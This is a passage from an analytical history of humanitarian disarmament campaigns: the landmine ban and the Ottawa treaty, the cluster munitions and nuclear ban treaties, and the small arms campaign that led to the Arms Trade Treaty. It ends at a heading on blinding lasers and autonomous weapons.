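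On the four measures, the ban had a narrow scope, great depth and no exceptions. Besides the ban, the campaign asked for mine clearance and victim assistance. These did not cause the trouble that extra demands caused elsewhere, because they concerned the same weapon and many members already did this work. They also gave poor, heavily mined countries a practical reason to support a treaty, since it might bring them money and expertise.

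The founders thought clearing mines would not be enough on its own. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains that mines were cheap and plentiful but slow and expensive to remove, so the campaign wanted to cut off the supply and create a stigma that would make fighters reluctant to use them. The founders did not favour stricter rules on use either. *Why the Ban on Landmines?* (2022), published by the campaign's present organisation, ICBL-CMC, argues that no rule or technical change could make the weapon discriminate between soldiers and civilians.

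The ICBL had no central office or secretariat. Members met regularly to agree on strategy, and each then chose the work that suited its country and expertise. By 1999 more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries belonged. The Carnegie Endowment notes that keeping them focused was difficult, because many of the larger ones also worked on other global problems. In response, the campaign kept giving them a plan of upcoming meetings and tasks. Williams thinks the loose structure was a strength, because members had no headquarters to leave the work to.

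### Why anti-vehicle mines stayed out

The campaign's ban did not cover anti-vehicle mines, the larger mines that armies lay against tanks and trucks, although these also kill civilians when a bus or tractor drives over one. Küchenmeister's *Antivehicle Mines with Antipersonnel Effects* cites estimates that they make up 15 to 20 per cent of all mines laid, and warns that some have fuses or tripwires that a person can set off. The German Initiative to Ban Landmines complained that the eventual treaty treated these mines as if they had never been part of the problem.

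The founders probably left out anti-tank mines for tactical reasons. Armies valued them much more than antipersonnel mines, and President Bill Clinton later called it "completely irresponsible" to send troops into combat without the most effective anti-tank mines available. Leaving them out may have avoided most of the military opposition, and if Küchenmeister's estimates are right, a ban on antipersonnel mines still covered at least 80 per cent of the mines in the ground.

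The campaign later tried to bring some of the anti-vehicle mines it had left out under the treaty. Many of these mines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, from the ICBL's research arm, Landmine Monitor, argues that the treaty already bans such a mine as antipersonnel if an innocent act, such as brushing against it, can trigger the device. Some governments read the treaty more narrowly. The German group kept pressing for a wider ban from within the coalition, which suggests that a member could dislike the limits of the demand and still work for it.

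### A humanitarian question

Diplomats had traditionally discussed mines as a technical military matter. At talks in Vienna in 1995, they concentrated on how armies should use mines and what technical standards the mines should meet. Campaigners instead asked whether the military benefit justified the harm to civilians, so they could concede that mines were sometimes useful and still demand a ban.

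The ICRC, the Red Cross body that had appealed against poison gas in 1918, called for a ban in 1994 after its surgeons had treated many mine victims. Unlike most campaigners, it had access to armed forces, while the ICBL was free to criticise governments by name. Some retired commanders also supported a ban, including General David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whom Clinton described as a "powerful, eloquent voice for banning landmines".

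Diana, Princess of Wales, brought the issue to a much larger audience in 1997 when she visited minefields in Angola and survivors in Bosnia. Stuart Maslen, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told the Mail & Guardian that people had previously talked about military and security implications, but her humanitarian view "did concentrate peoples minds". She died on 31 August, the day before the final negotiations opened.

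The change of framing also affected the negotiations. Diplomats usually negotiate disarmament agreements by consensus and include detailed verification, but humanitarian law has an older tradition of adopting rules by vote, including rules that some powerful states may not accept at first. Once governments regarded mines as a humanitarian problem, they had a respectable precedent for going ahead without everyone's agreement.

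An early draft of the treaty justified the ban by calling mines excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Delegates from some governments objected because this implied that armies had already been breaking the law by using them, so the drafters removed the phrase from the ban itself. The preamble still based the treaty partly on the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, although the United States and Britain objected.

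### The 1996 protocol and Canada's challenge

A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already regulated mines. Governments reviewed the protocol in 1995 and 1996, in the same talks that produced an early ban on blinding lasers. But they decided by consensus, and several governments with large stocks of mines did not want to give them up.

The amended protocol of 3 May 1996 allowed armies to keep using antipersonnel mines, but it banned those that ordinary detectors would miss and required mines outside marked and guarded areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. Governments could take up to nine years to meet these technical standards. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998), who both negotiated the later treaty for the ICRC, describe "widespread dismay" at the result, because more than 40 states already supported a total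 ban. They also criticise the protocol for covering only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, since a government could claim that an obvious antipersonnel mine had some other primary purpose.

That spring the ICBL began meeting with governments that favoured a ban. Some campaigners feared that the governments would take over the process and weaken the demand. When the review conference ended, Canada offered to host a separate meeting of supporters.

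Fifty governments took part in the Ottawa conference in October 1996, and 24 more sent observers. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Williams writes that even truly pro-ban governments were "horrified". They had come to discuss a plan for a ban and now had to negotiate a treaty in about a year or explain why they would not.

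Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to "pursue vigorously" a ban. The United States had sponsored the resolution but preferred to negotiate at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus.

The organisers' most important decision was to require governments to accept the basic demand, a comprehensive ban, before they could help decide the treaty's wording. In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, where 97 signed a declaration in favour of such a ban. Only governments that supported the declaration could take part fully in the final negotiations in Oslo. The rest could send observers, who had no vote.

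Verification caused less delay than it had in the talks on nuclear testing. Germany wanted fairly strong inspections, while Mexico at first opposed verification altogether. The ICRC urged governments not to let the question hold up the ban. The governments agreed that each state would report on itself every year, with fact-finding missions if other states had doubts. This was a weak system for a weapon that is easy to hide, and the ICBL later set up *Landmine Monitor* to carry out its own checks.

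### What the United States asked for in Oslo

The Clinton administration had called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines since 1994, but it stayed out of the Canadian process until 18 August 1997. Two weeks later its negotiators arrived in Oslo with a package of amendments that they wanted the other governments to accept as a whole. The Institute for Policy Studies counts five: an exception for Korea, permission for its "mixed" anti-tank systems, a nine-year delay, a way to opt out of the treaty, and a right to sign with reservations.

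Clinton explained the Korean exception in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). The United States had 37,000 troops in South Korea, facing a million North Koreans only 27 miles from Seoul. Mines along the border would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. He said the mines lay in marked areas with no villages, so they were not causing the harm the treaty was meant to stop.

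The American amendment exempted operations under a United Nations command where such a command had concluded an armistice, without mentioning Korea. Delegates discussed it at length but rejected it. Other governments could also describe their borders as special. Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security and territory were seriously threatened, which almost any army at war could claim. Maslen and Herby report that delegates had rejected a similar exception for "exceptional circumstances" because they thought it would undermine the whole treaty.

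The request for a delay was the closest to a workable compromise. The American negotiators eventually dropped the explicit exception for Korea and asked for up to nine years before certain duties applied, which would have let them keep their mines there while they developed alternatives. The Independent reported that delegates had been discussing a transition of only two years. The Spokesman-Review calculated that a nine-year deferral, added to the ten years the draft already allowed for removing mines from the ground, could postpone full compliance for 19 years. Any state could have chosen the delay, not only the United States.

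The dispute over mixed systems was about whether to add the word "near" to the treaty. The American weapons scattered anti-tank mines together with antipersonnel mines, which stopped enemy soldiers from clearing a path. The draft allowed an anti-vehicle mine to have an anti-handling device if the device was part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* explains that adding "or near" would have permitted three American systems. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) quotes a negotiator who compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Nobody could say how close "near" was, and a separate mine that kills a person walking past does so wherever the anti-tank mine lies.

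Clinton reasonably objected that the treaty protected other countries' anti-tank designs but not American ones, even though the American mines destroyed or deactivated themselves. He said that in thousands of tests only one had failed to do so on time, and it was an hour late. But an exception for self-destructing mines would have required inspectors to tell safe mines from unsafe ones, and it would have given every producer a reason to claim that its model was reliable.

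The final dispute concerned withdrawal. The Austrian draft had allowed a state to leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States wanted the right to withdraw if it was attacked. Other governments feared that the ban would disappear when soldiers were most tempted to use mines, and some wanted no right of withdrawal at all. They agreed that a state could leave six months after giving notice, but that if it was at war when the six months ended, it would remain bound until the war was over. They also kept the ban on reservations that Austria had copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

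### Why the coalition refused

The conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, but the chairman, South Africa's Jacob Selebi, never called a vote and instead judged for himself where most governments stood. About a third of the 90 states that participated fully were African, including Angola and Mozambique, two of the world's most heavily mined countries. If all 90 had voted, an amendment would have needed 60 votes, so the African group and a few allies could have blocked any amendment they opposed.

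Other governments were more flexible. Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the American demands, and Japan also wanted states to be able to defer the ban. Shortly before the negotiations ended, Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton and suggested dropping every American demand except the long deferral. The ICBL and the strictest governments denounced the idea, even though Canada had started the process. This seriously tested the coalition's unity, since many coalitions would have split over whether to accept a delay in return for a superpower's signature.

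Delegates also doubted that a concession would bring in anyone besides the United States. Velin heard in the corridors that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the text would make it less clear without persuading them to join. On 17 September the American delegation withdrew its proposals, and the next day the conference adopted the treaty. Axworthy said that its supporters were "not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

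The refusal produced an unusually clear treaty text. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. The negotiators removed the word "primarily" from the definition. They were more lenient about work that poor governments could not finish quickly, allowing four years to destroy stockpiles, instead of the one year in Austria's first draft, and ten years to clear minefields, with extensions for countries that needed them. States may also keep a small number of mines for training deminers.

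The drawback was that the United States did not join the treaty. Clinton had promised alternatives to most antipersonnel mines by 2003 and to those in Korea by 2006, but later presidents repeatedly changed the policy. American mines stayed in Korea, and in 2024 President Joe Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which a treaty member could not lawfully have done.

A compromise might not have changed this. The Senate would still have had to approve the treaty, and Jesse Helms, the chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it. Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1997) quotes him calling any treaty that banned self-destructing "smart" mines "a 'dumb' treaty". Two years later the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty. The coalition might therefore have weakened its treaty and gained a US signature but no ratification. Senator Patrick Leahy,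 who supported the ban, blamed the administration for arriving late with demands that "had no chance of being accepted".

The opposition was also weaker than the lobby that had defeated the Geneva Protocol in the Senate in 1926. The Pentagon resisted strongly, but mines were cheap and no large industry depended on them. The American response was closer to co-optation than backlash. Clinton called his restrictions on older, long-lasting mines a "ban" and offered to seek an export ban in Geneva, while keeping the mines his forces wanted.

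### What the treaty changed

By the usual count, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, although Williams and the two ICRC negotiators give 121. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it. Its membership reached 166 in 2025. Lebanon then joined and five European states left, so it now has 162 members.

Those members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. This is the best evidence that the treaty changed behaviour, since governments gave up weapons they owned. States outside the treaty may still hold 45 to 50 million, more than half of them in Russia.

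Mine clearance has gone further than some observers expected. In 1997 the Arms Control Association reported that Mozambique might have three million mines in the ground and had removed only 30,000 in five years. At that rate clearance would have taken 500 years, but Mozambique declared itself free of known minefields in 2015. This also suggests that the original estimate was far too high. Clearance continues elsewhere. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from MAG, one of the campaign's founders, reports that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025.

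Casualties fell for years and then rose:

| Year | People killed or injured | Basis of the figure |
|---|---:|---|
| Mid-1990s | more than 25,000 a year | Clinton's estimate for landmines |
| 2008 | just over 5,000 | recorded cases |
| 2013 | under 4,000 | recorded cases |
| 2020 | about 7,000 | recorded cases |
| 2025 | at least 6,929 | recorded cases |

The first figure is an estimate and is not comparable with the others, because *Landmine Monitor* counts only known cases and certainly misses some. The later figures also include unexploded shells and bombs, and improvised mines laid by armed groups. The fall to 2013 was probably real, but the table cannot show how much of it the treaty caused, because several heavily mined countries also stopped fighting.

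MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that casualties rose 10 per cent from 2024 to 2025 and that civilians made up about 84 per cent of the victims. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, gives at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured; the fate of another 44 is not recorded. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where many people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. These two countries account for half the world total, and neither has joined the treaty.

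For a long time, most states outside the treaty still refrained from using antipersonnel mines. Global Issues cites ICBL figures showing that 15 governments probably used them in 1999, but only Myanmar and Russia did so from 2007 to 2009. The United States has barely used them since the 1991 Gulf War. The latest report, however, found new use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, as well as by Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty, and by armed groups in at least a dozen countries.

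The campaign stayed active after it won the treaty, unlike the movement against nuclear testing, which faded after 1963. The treaty left it with specific work, such as persuading governments to ratify, checking their reports and pressing for money to clear mines. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 115 organisations and individuals in 95 countries researched one edition of the monitoring report. Most of the supporters who stayed were organisations with staff and a continuing interest in mines, so the campaign was less likely to fade than a movement that relied on public fear.

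### The European withdrawals and Ukraine

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025 (Human Rights Watch 2025). Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

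The five governments said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. All five border Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Finland had been hesitant from the start. It attended the Oslo talks only as an observer, asked for much more time to destroy its stockpile, and did not join until 2012. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Europe was again planning for antipersonnel mines.

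These withdrawals were legal because none of the five was at war. Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the clause agreed in Oslo would have kept it bound until the fighting ended. Instead, it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls this unlawful. A speaker at the report's launch, recorded in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), pointed out that the ban applies "under any circumstances" and that the treaty forbids reservations and unilateral exemptions.

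The legal argument is strong, but it did not stop Ukraine from using mines. The negotiators had foreseen that a country under attack would want to leave the treaty, and their clause denied it a lawful way to do so. But the clause did not change the country's military situation. Ukraine was fighting an invader that used mines extensively and had no obligation to stop.

The treaty's strictness also affected the five withdrawals. If it had allowed an exception for threatened borders, Finland and Poland might have remained members while laying mines. The treaty would then have more members, but its ban would be conditional, like the Geneva Protocol's. The stricter treaty at least makes it obvious when a government has abandoned the rule. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) warns that new use and production are now undermining the ban.

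### The 2008 ban on cluster munitions

Campaigners soon tried the same approach on cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode and then act much like landmines. After talks under the CCW stalled in November 2006, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate separately. They met in Oslo in February 2007 and promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

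That phrase led to the main dispute. Governments had mostly agreed on what an antipersonnel mine was and argued about exceptions, but a government could support a ban on cluster munitions and then say that its own model did not cause unacceptable harm. Britain defended the M85, whose small bombs were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact. Researchers in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the M85 in 2006, found that about 10 per cent of the small bombs had still not exploded, which made reliability figures from tests a poor basis for an exemption.

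In Dublin in May 2008, negotiators wrote a definition that covered the M85 and nearly every other cluster munition in use. They excluded a weapon only if it contained fewer than ten small bombs and each bomb weighed more than four kilograms, could detect and attack a single target, and had one electronic system to destroy it and another to deactivate it. A weapon that met only four of these five conditions was still illegal. Several European countries could keep advanced anti-tank shells that met all five.

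Britain gave up its cluster munitions during the conference, and 107 states adopted the convention. America's allies won a clause allowing them to take part in military operations with countries that had not joined. Campaigners disliked it, but the United States had lobbied hard for it and NATO members did not want to choose between the treaty and the alliance.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has more than 100 members, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not among them. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying them to Kyiv in 2023. Lithuania became the first member to leave in March 2025, a few months before it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty. MAG reports that casualties from cluster munitions rose by almost 240 per cent in the latest annual survey.

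### The 2017 nuclear ban treaty

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, modelled itself on the landmine campaign. It emphasised what a nuclear explosion would do to people and hospitals, and sought a ban without waiting for the nuclear-armed countries. Governments held three conferences on these humanitarian effects in 2013 and 2014, and the UN General Assembly then called for negotiations on a ban.

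On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and neither has any member of NATO. Britain, France and the United States said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. The largest powers also stayed out of the landmine treaty, but many of its members owned mines and had to destroy them, whereas no member of the nuclear treaty has had to dismantle a warhead.

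Supporters expect the treaty to work more slowly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable and persuading banks and pension funds not to invest in the companies that make them. Some investors have changed their policies, but the treaty has had little visible effect so far on the states that have nuclear weapons, most of which are modernising their arsenals. These governments regard nuclear weapons as the basis of their security, whereas most armies could replace antipersonnel mines with other weapons or do without them.

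### Bans without the main powers

Critics say such treaties mainly disarm the states least likely to cause harm. Clinton argued in 1997 that governments would never solve the problem until the producers stopped making, selling and using mines, and noted that the major producers had not been in Oslo. On this view, a modest rule that includes Russia, China, India and Pakistan could save more lives than a perfect one they ignore. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 106-2* made this case for the 1996 protocol. The recent withdrawals strengthen the criticism, because five democracies concluded that the ban had left them at a disadvantage against a neighbour that never joined.

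The proposed alternative also has a weakness, because a rule can attract the main powers by requiring very little of them. The Senate committee recommended the protocol partly because it would have "little or no impact on the United States Armed Forces", and Russia and Myanmar were free to keep using mines under it. The Conference on Disarmament, which Clinton preferred, has never produced a landmine treaty.

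Defenders reply that humanitarian rules have often started without the strongest states. Maslen and Herby cite the slow ratification of the Geneva Protocol and the vote of two major powers in 1899 against banning dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. Most states eventually observed both rules. The number of governments using mines fell after 1999, which is good evidence for this argument because some of those that stopped had not joined the treaty. Fewer wars between states probably also contributed to the decline.

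The defenders of a strict ban have the better case for landmines before 2022. The treaty's members destroyed a large share of the world's stockpile, and a treaty weak enough for the United States to accept would probably not have persuaded Russia or China to join. The defenders' case is weaker for weapons that the countries holding them consider essential, as the nuclear ban treaty suggests, and for members that expect an invasion by a country outside the ban.

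## The small arms campaign: many demands at once, 1998–2014

In December 1997, while governments were in Ottawa to sign the landmine treaty, campaigners held a working session there on small arms, which are guns that one person can carry, such as pistols and rifles. *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001) dates the first coordinated campaigning on small arms to that session. Diplomats usually discuss small arms together with light weapons, such as mortars, that need a small crew.

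Small arms killed far more people than mines did. Human Rights Watch's *Major New Campaign Launched Against Small Arms Proliferation* (1999) put the toll at three million civilians since 1990, or more than 300,000 a year, while Clinton estimated that mines killed or injured more than 25,000 people a year. The campaign's figure was rough and possibly much too high, but even a tenth of it would have exceeded the toll from mines.

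### Why nobody asked for a ban

Landmine campaigners could argue that no army could use an antipersonnel mine without endangering civilians. Small arms campaigners could not say the same of rifles, because soldiers and police officers can aim them. Many countries also let hunters and sport shooters own rifles. Governments regarded guns as essential to their right of self-defence, even in Africa, which suffered most from the trade. In a joint declaration in December 2000, African states asked countries outside Africa to sell arms only to governments and licensed traders, but did not accept the same limit themselves.

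Campaigners therefore needed to ask for something other than a ban. In October 1998, 180 people from 100 organisations met in Brussels to plan the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA), which they launched in May 1999. According to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Towards an International Action Network on Small Arms* (1999), they agreed on codes of conduct for arms exports, action against trafficking, the return of former fighters to civilian life, poverty reduction and the reversal of "cultures of violence". Members also wanted secure stockpiles, limits on civilian ownership, help for survivors, and a system for marking and tracing guns. In such a system, factories stamp each gun with a unique mark so that investigators who find it in a war zone can look for its last legal owner.

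The list was long partly because the groups disagreed about what the problem was. *Norm-Building in Security Spaces* (Krause 2001) explains how each view led to a different policy. Groups worried about crime wanted stricter national gun laws. Human rights groups objected to a campaign limited to illegal trafficking, because governments often committed abuses with guns they had bought legally. Others cared most about export controls or rebuilding after wars. Someone proposed a single convention against the "indiscriminate and unlawful use" of light weapons, but it did not win general support and the campaigners dropped it.

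The most consequential disagreement was about civilian guns. Avant reports in *Governance Shifts in Security* that some advocates wanted to focus on illicit arms in conflict zones, while others wanted to ally with gun control movements in more stable countries. The broader approach had prevailed by the time IANSA launched.

Some observers thought this was a mistake. Brem and Rutherford quote a warning that IANSA covered "virtually everything" to do with human security. In February 2000, three of the leading groups started a separate project for more achievable goals, such as destroying surplus weapons. IANSA's loose agenda probably helped keep some 300 groups together, but they had no equivalent of the landmine ban to hold governments to. Krause points out that this also made it hard to tell whether the campaign was having any effect.

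### The gun lobby goes international

American gun owners already had a powerful lobby, the National Rifle Association (NRA). After Australia tightened its gun laws in the early 1990s, the head of an Australian shooters' association asked the NRA to help set up an international forum. Gun groups founded one in 1993 and a second in 1997, the World Forum on the Future of Sport Shooting Activities, which aimed to resist gun control at the United Nations.

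The political scientist Clifford Bob made this conflict a central case in his work on transnational campaigning. Most scholars had studied only the groups that wanted new rules, but Bob's *Packing heat* (2010) argues that opponents often mobilise too, and follow the advocates through every stage of policymaking. In Duck of Minerva's *The Global Right Wing* (2012), he adds that the two sides copy each other's methods. The gun groups formed a network, obtained official standing at the UN and made their own human rights claim, that people have a right to defend their lives with a gun.

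The gun groups organised internationally before IANSA existed, so they cannot have formed as a backlash against its agenda. But the agenda did give them a reason to treat a conference about war zones as a threat to gun owners at home. At the 2001 UN conference, a speaker from the Million Mom March, an American gun control group, called for licensing gun owners and registering guns in the United States, according to the United Nations. In 2002 IANSA appointed Rebecca Peters, who had led the campaign for stricter gun laws in Australia, as its director. The NRA's lobbying arm later quoted her as writing that the UN's agreement on small arms did not mention civilian guns but that "such regulation is implied" (NRA-ILA, 2008).

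Gun owners also had a reason to oppose even modest rules. NRA-ILA's *Gun activists get say at U.N. summit* (2006) quotes an American collector of antique rifles who told delegates that if they affected "even a few" hunters or sport shooters, "you do it to all of us".

### The 2001 Programme of Action

Unlike the landmine campaign, the small arms campaign stayed inside the UN's consensus talks. UN officials feared losing another disarmament issue, and IANSA pressed for a formal UN conference because it hoped for binding commitments. The conference opened in New York on 9 July 2001.

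Governments had already agreed on about 60 per cent of a text of 86 paragraphs. Small Arms Survey (2002), a yearbook from a research group in Geneva, describes how drafters had reached that point partly by removing the most controversial language. On the first day John Bolton, an American under-secretary of state, listed what the United States would still not accept:

- limits on legal trade and manufacture
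- support for international advocacy by non-governmental groups
- a ban on civilian possession
- a rule that states could supply arms only to governments
- a compulsory review conference

Bolton also made a practical argument, in addition to his constitutional one. In the United Nations' *United States Briefing on Small Arms Conference* (2001), he noted that the army's automatic M-16 had a civilian counterpart, the AR-15, so a rule for military weapons might end up covering civilian ones. The delegates in 1925 had faced a similar problem with gases that were also industrial chemicals. The 2001 conference adopted no definition of small arms.

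By the last night only two paragraphs were still in dispute, one on civilian possession and one on supplies to non-state armed groups. African states held out for both until about six in the morning on 21 July. They gave way in return for a statement by the conference president, Camilo Reyes, who regretted that "the concerns of one State" had prevented agreement. The United States, for its part, accepted a 2006 follow-up conference.

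The resulting Programme of Action is not legally binding. Governments promised to control the production and export of small arms, keep track of official stocks, and collect and destroy weapons after wars. They did not commit to negotiating treaties on tracing or on brokers, who arrange arms deals between other parties. The programme also left out common export criteria and any mention of human rights violations. Human Rights Watch called it a "Program of Inaction".

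Bob (2012), in *Shootout at United Nations Plaza*, attributes much of this "gutting" to the gun groups and notes that their representatives, including NRA board member Bob Barr, sat on the American delegation. The Small Arms Survey also thinks the gun groups shaped the text more than IANSA did, because they had influenced one decisive government.

That explanation fits the paragraph on civilian guns better than the one on armed groups. The United States had already forced European governments to drop a similar rule on armed groups in November 2000, when Clinton was still president. It wanted to remain free to arm rebels it supported, a motive that had little to do with hunters. Other governments had their own objections. China refused any mention of human rights violations, Arab states disliked transparency, and many delegations were content to "hide behind the US stance". If the United States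 had given way, some of those delegations would probably have had to object openly.

### The failed review of 2006

IANSA wanted the review conference to add stronger commitments. The 2001 agreement contained nothing on civilian ownership, but the NRA treated it as the first step towards confiscation. Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's executive vice president, published a book claiming that the UN had chosen the Fourth of July for a "global gun ban summit". The conference ran from late June into July, but the UN building was closed on the fourth.

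NRA members sent tens of thousands of letters, according to the Arms Control Association. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, felt obliged to open the meeting by saying that delegates were not negotiating a global gun ban. NRA-ILA's *U.S. Supports Right To Bear Arms At UN Small Arms Conference* (2006) lists the American "red lines", which now included any international regulation of ammunition. The conference ended without an agreed document. Its president, Prasad Kariyawasam of Sri Lanka, partly blamed American views on follow-up meetings, because he did not think most governments were ready to accept those views.

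The conflict had also spread beyond the UN by October 2005, when Brazilians voted on whether to ban the sale of guns and ammunition to civilians. Most voters supported the ban at first, but opponents, advised by the NRA, presented gun ownership as a right the government was about to take away. Voters rejected the ban by about two to one. The NRA's help may not have been decisive, since many Brazilians did not trust the police to protect them, but the campaign shows that opponents could take an argument abroad as readily as IANSA could.

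### Control Arms and a single treaty

Amnesty International, Oxfam and IANSA launched the Control Arms campaign in 2003. Shooting UK, a magazine hostile to the campaign, quotes the campaign's two aims: a treaty to regulate all international arms movements, and "effective arms control at regional, national and community levels". Only the treaty went to negotiation, and it became the campaign's main demand.

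This reduced the number of demands but widened the scope. The treaty would cover tanks, warships, combat aircraft and missiles as well as guns. It would also be shallow, since it would regulate transfers between countries without restricting what governments or citizens could own. Avant writes that advocates hoped small arms would fare better as one category among many.

In December 2006 the UN General Assembly voted to begin work on a treaty, with only the United States against. The Obama administration reversed that position in 2009, on condition that the negotiating conference work by consensus. The first conference ended without agreement in July 2012, after the United States asked for more time.

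The gun lobby still opposed the narrower demand. That month LaPierre told Fox News that the treaty would require Americans to turn over their firearms to the government. His interviewer reminded him that the treaty concerned global, not domestic, sales (Arms Control Association, 2012).

At a second conference, on 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Syria complained, among other things, that the text did not ban supplying armed groups, a ban the United States had blocked in 2001. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough. On 2 April it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour, and Russia, China and India were among the 23 states that abstained. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, three months after the fiftieth ratification.

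Under the treaty, a government must refuse a transfer if it knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It must assess other exports and refuse any that carry an "overriding" risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The exporting government makes that judgement itself and may weigh the danger against the contribution the arms would make to peace and security.

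American support was never secure. In March 2013, before the final vote at the UN, the Senate voted 53 to 46 against joining the treaty. The United States signed it that September but did not ratify it. In April 2019 President Donald Trump announced at the NRA's annual meeting that he was withdrawing the signature, and the government notified the UN in July. President Biden did not restore it.

### What the treaty has changed

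More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, including most large European exporters and, since 2020, China. The United States, the largest exporter, and Russia have not joined.

There is little evidence that members export differently. Britain and France kept selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen, despite repeated reports of air strikes on civilians. The global volume of major weapons transfers was about the same in 2020–24 as in 2010–14. Members must report their exports and imports every year, but many file late or not at all, and some keep their reports confidential.

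The treaty has had more visible effects in court. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied partly on the treaty when it ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the appeal court had gone too far, but told the government to reassess the licence. Britain suspended about 30 licences for Israel in September 2024 but exempted most F-35 parts, and the High Court refused to overturn the exemption. Such cases let campaigners challenge exports in a way they could not under the Programme of Action, although these disputes concerned aircraft rather than the rifles that prompted the campaign.

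Avant reports that the compromises needed to pass the treaty left its provisions on importing, transporting and brokering small arms weaker than the non-binding promises governments made in 2001. The treaty also leaves out most of the world's guns. A 2017 estimate put the total at about one billion, around 85 per cent of them in civilian hands. *Globalization and the Kalashnikov* argues that great powers and defence companies "captured" the treaty process and gained legitimacy from working with human rights groups.

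### Was the agenda or the subject to blame?

Some opponents said they would have accepted a narrower agenda. The Heritage Foundation's *Gunning for Gun Rights* (2001) said that a conference limited to marking guns and recording shipments would be "time well spent". The Australian shooters' association, in SSAA (2006), blamed the review's failure on IANSA, which it said had brought in sporting guns instead of concentrating on surplus military weapons. Both groups had an interest in saying so, and might have found other objections to a narrower text.

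Better evidence comes from cases where governments took up one part of the agenda at a time. In 2001 they concluded a binding protocol on the illegal manufacture and trafficking of firearms, which excluded sales between states. They agreed on non-binding rules for marking and tracing weapons in 2005 and for managing ammunition in 2023. This suggests that the broad agenda delayed some measures that most governments could accept.

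It does not explain the gun lobby's opposition nearly as well. The NRA fought the Arms Trade Treaty even after campaigners had dropped domestic gun control from the negotiations. It still opposes the Programme of Action, and NRA-ILA's *UN Officials Declare “We Have Lawyers”* (2026) accuses officials of "procedural gamesmanship" at a meeting that June. This evidence is imperfect, because gun owners could remember the earlier demands of IANSA's members. But any serious rule on guns would probably have alarmed the NRA, whereas mines had no comparable group of civilian owners to defend them.

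The change to one demand also coincided with a new American president and, eventually, a vote that no single state could block. Control Arms would probably have failed to win any worthwhile treaty in March 2013 if adoption had required consensus. A vote in 2001 might have saved the two deleted paragraphs, but it would have lost the participation of the United States and perhaps of the states behind it.

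Avant blames the insistence on binding law, not the number of demands or the subject alone. In 2000 the gun maker Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to make its guns harder for children to fire and to require its dealers to run background checks. Gun control advocates distrusted the agreement because it fell short of law, and the company's sales plummeted because of an NRA boycott. Avant contrasts this with private military companies, which negotiated a code of conduct with governments and human rights groups. The United States later built that code into its contracts. The comparison is useful but somewhat unfair to the small arms campaign, because the military companies wanted respectability and depended on a few large clients, while a gun maker that compromised could lose its customers within months.

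## Weapons opposed before they were used: blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

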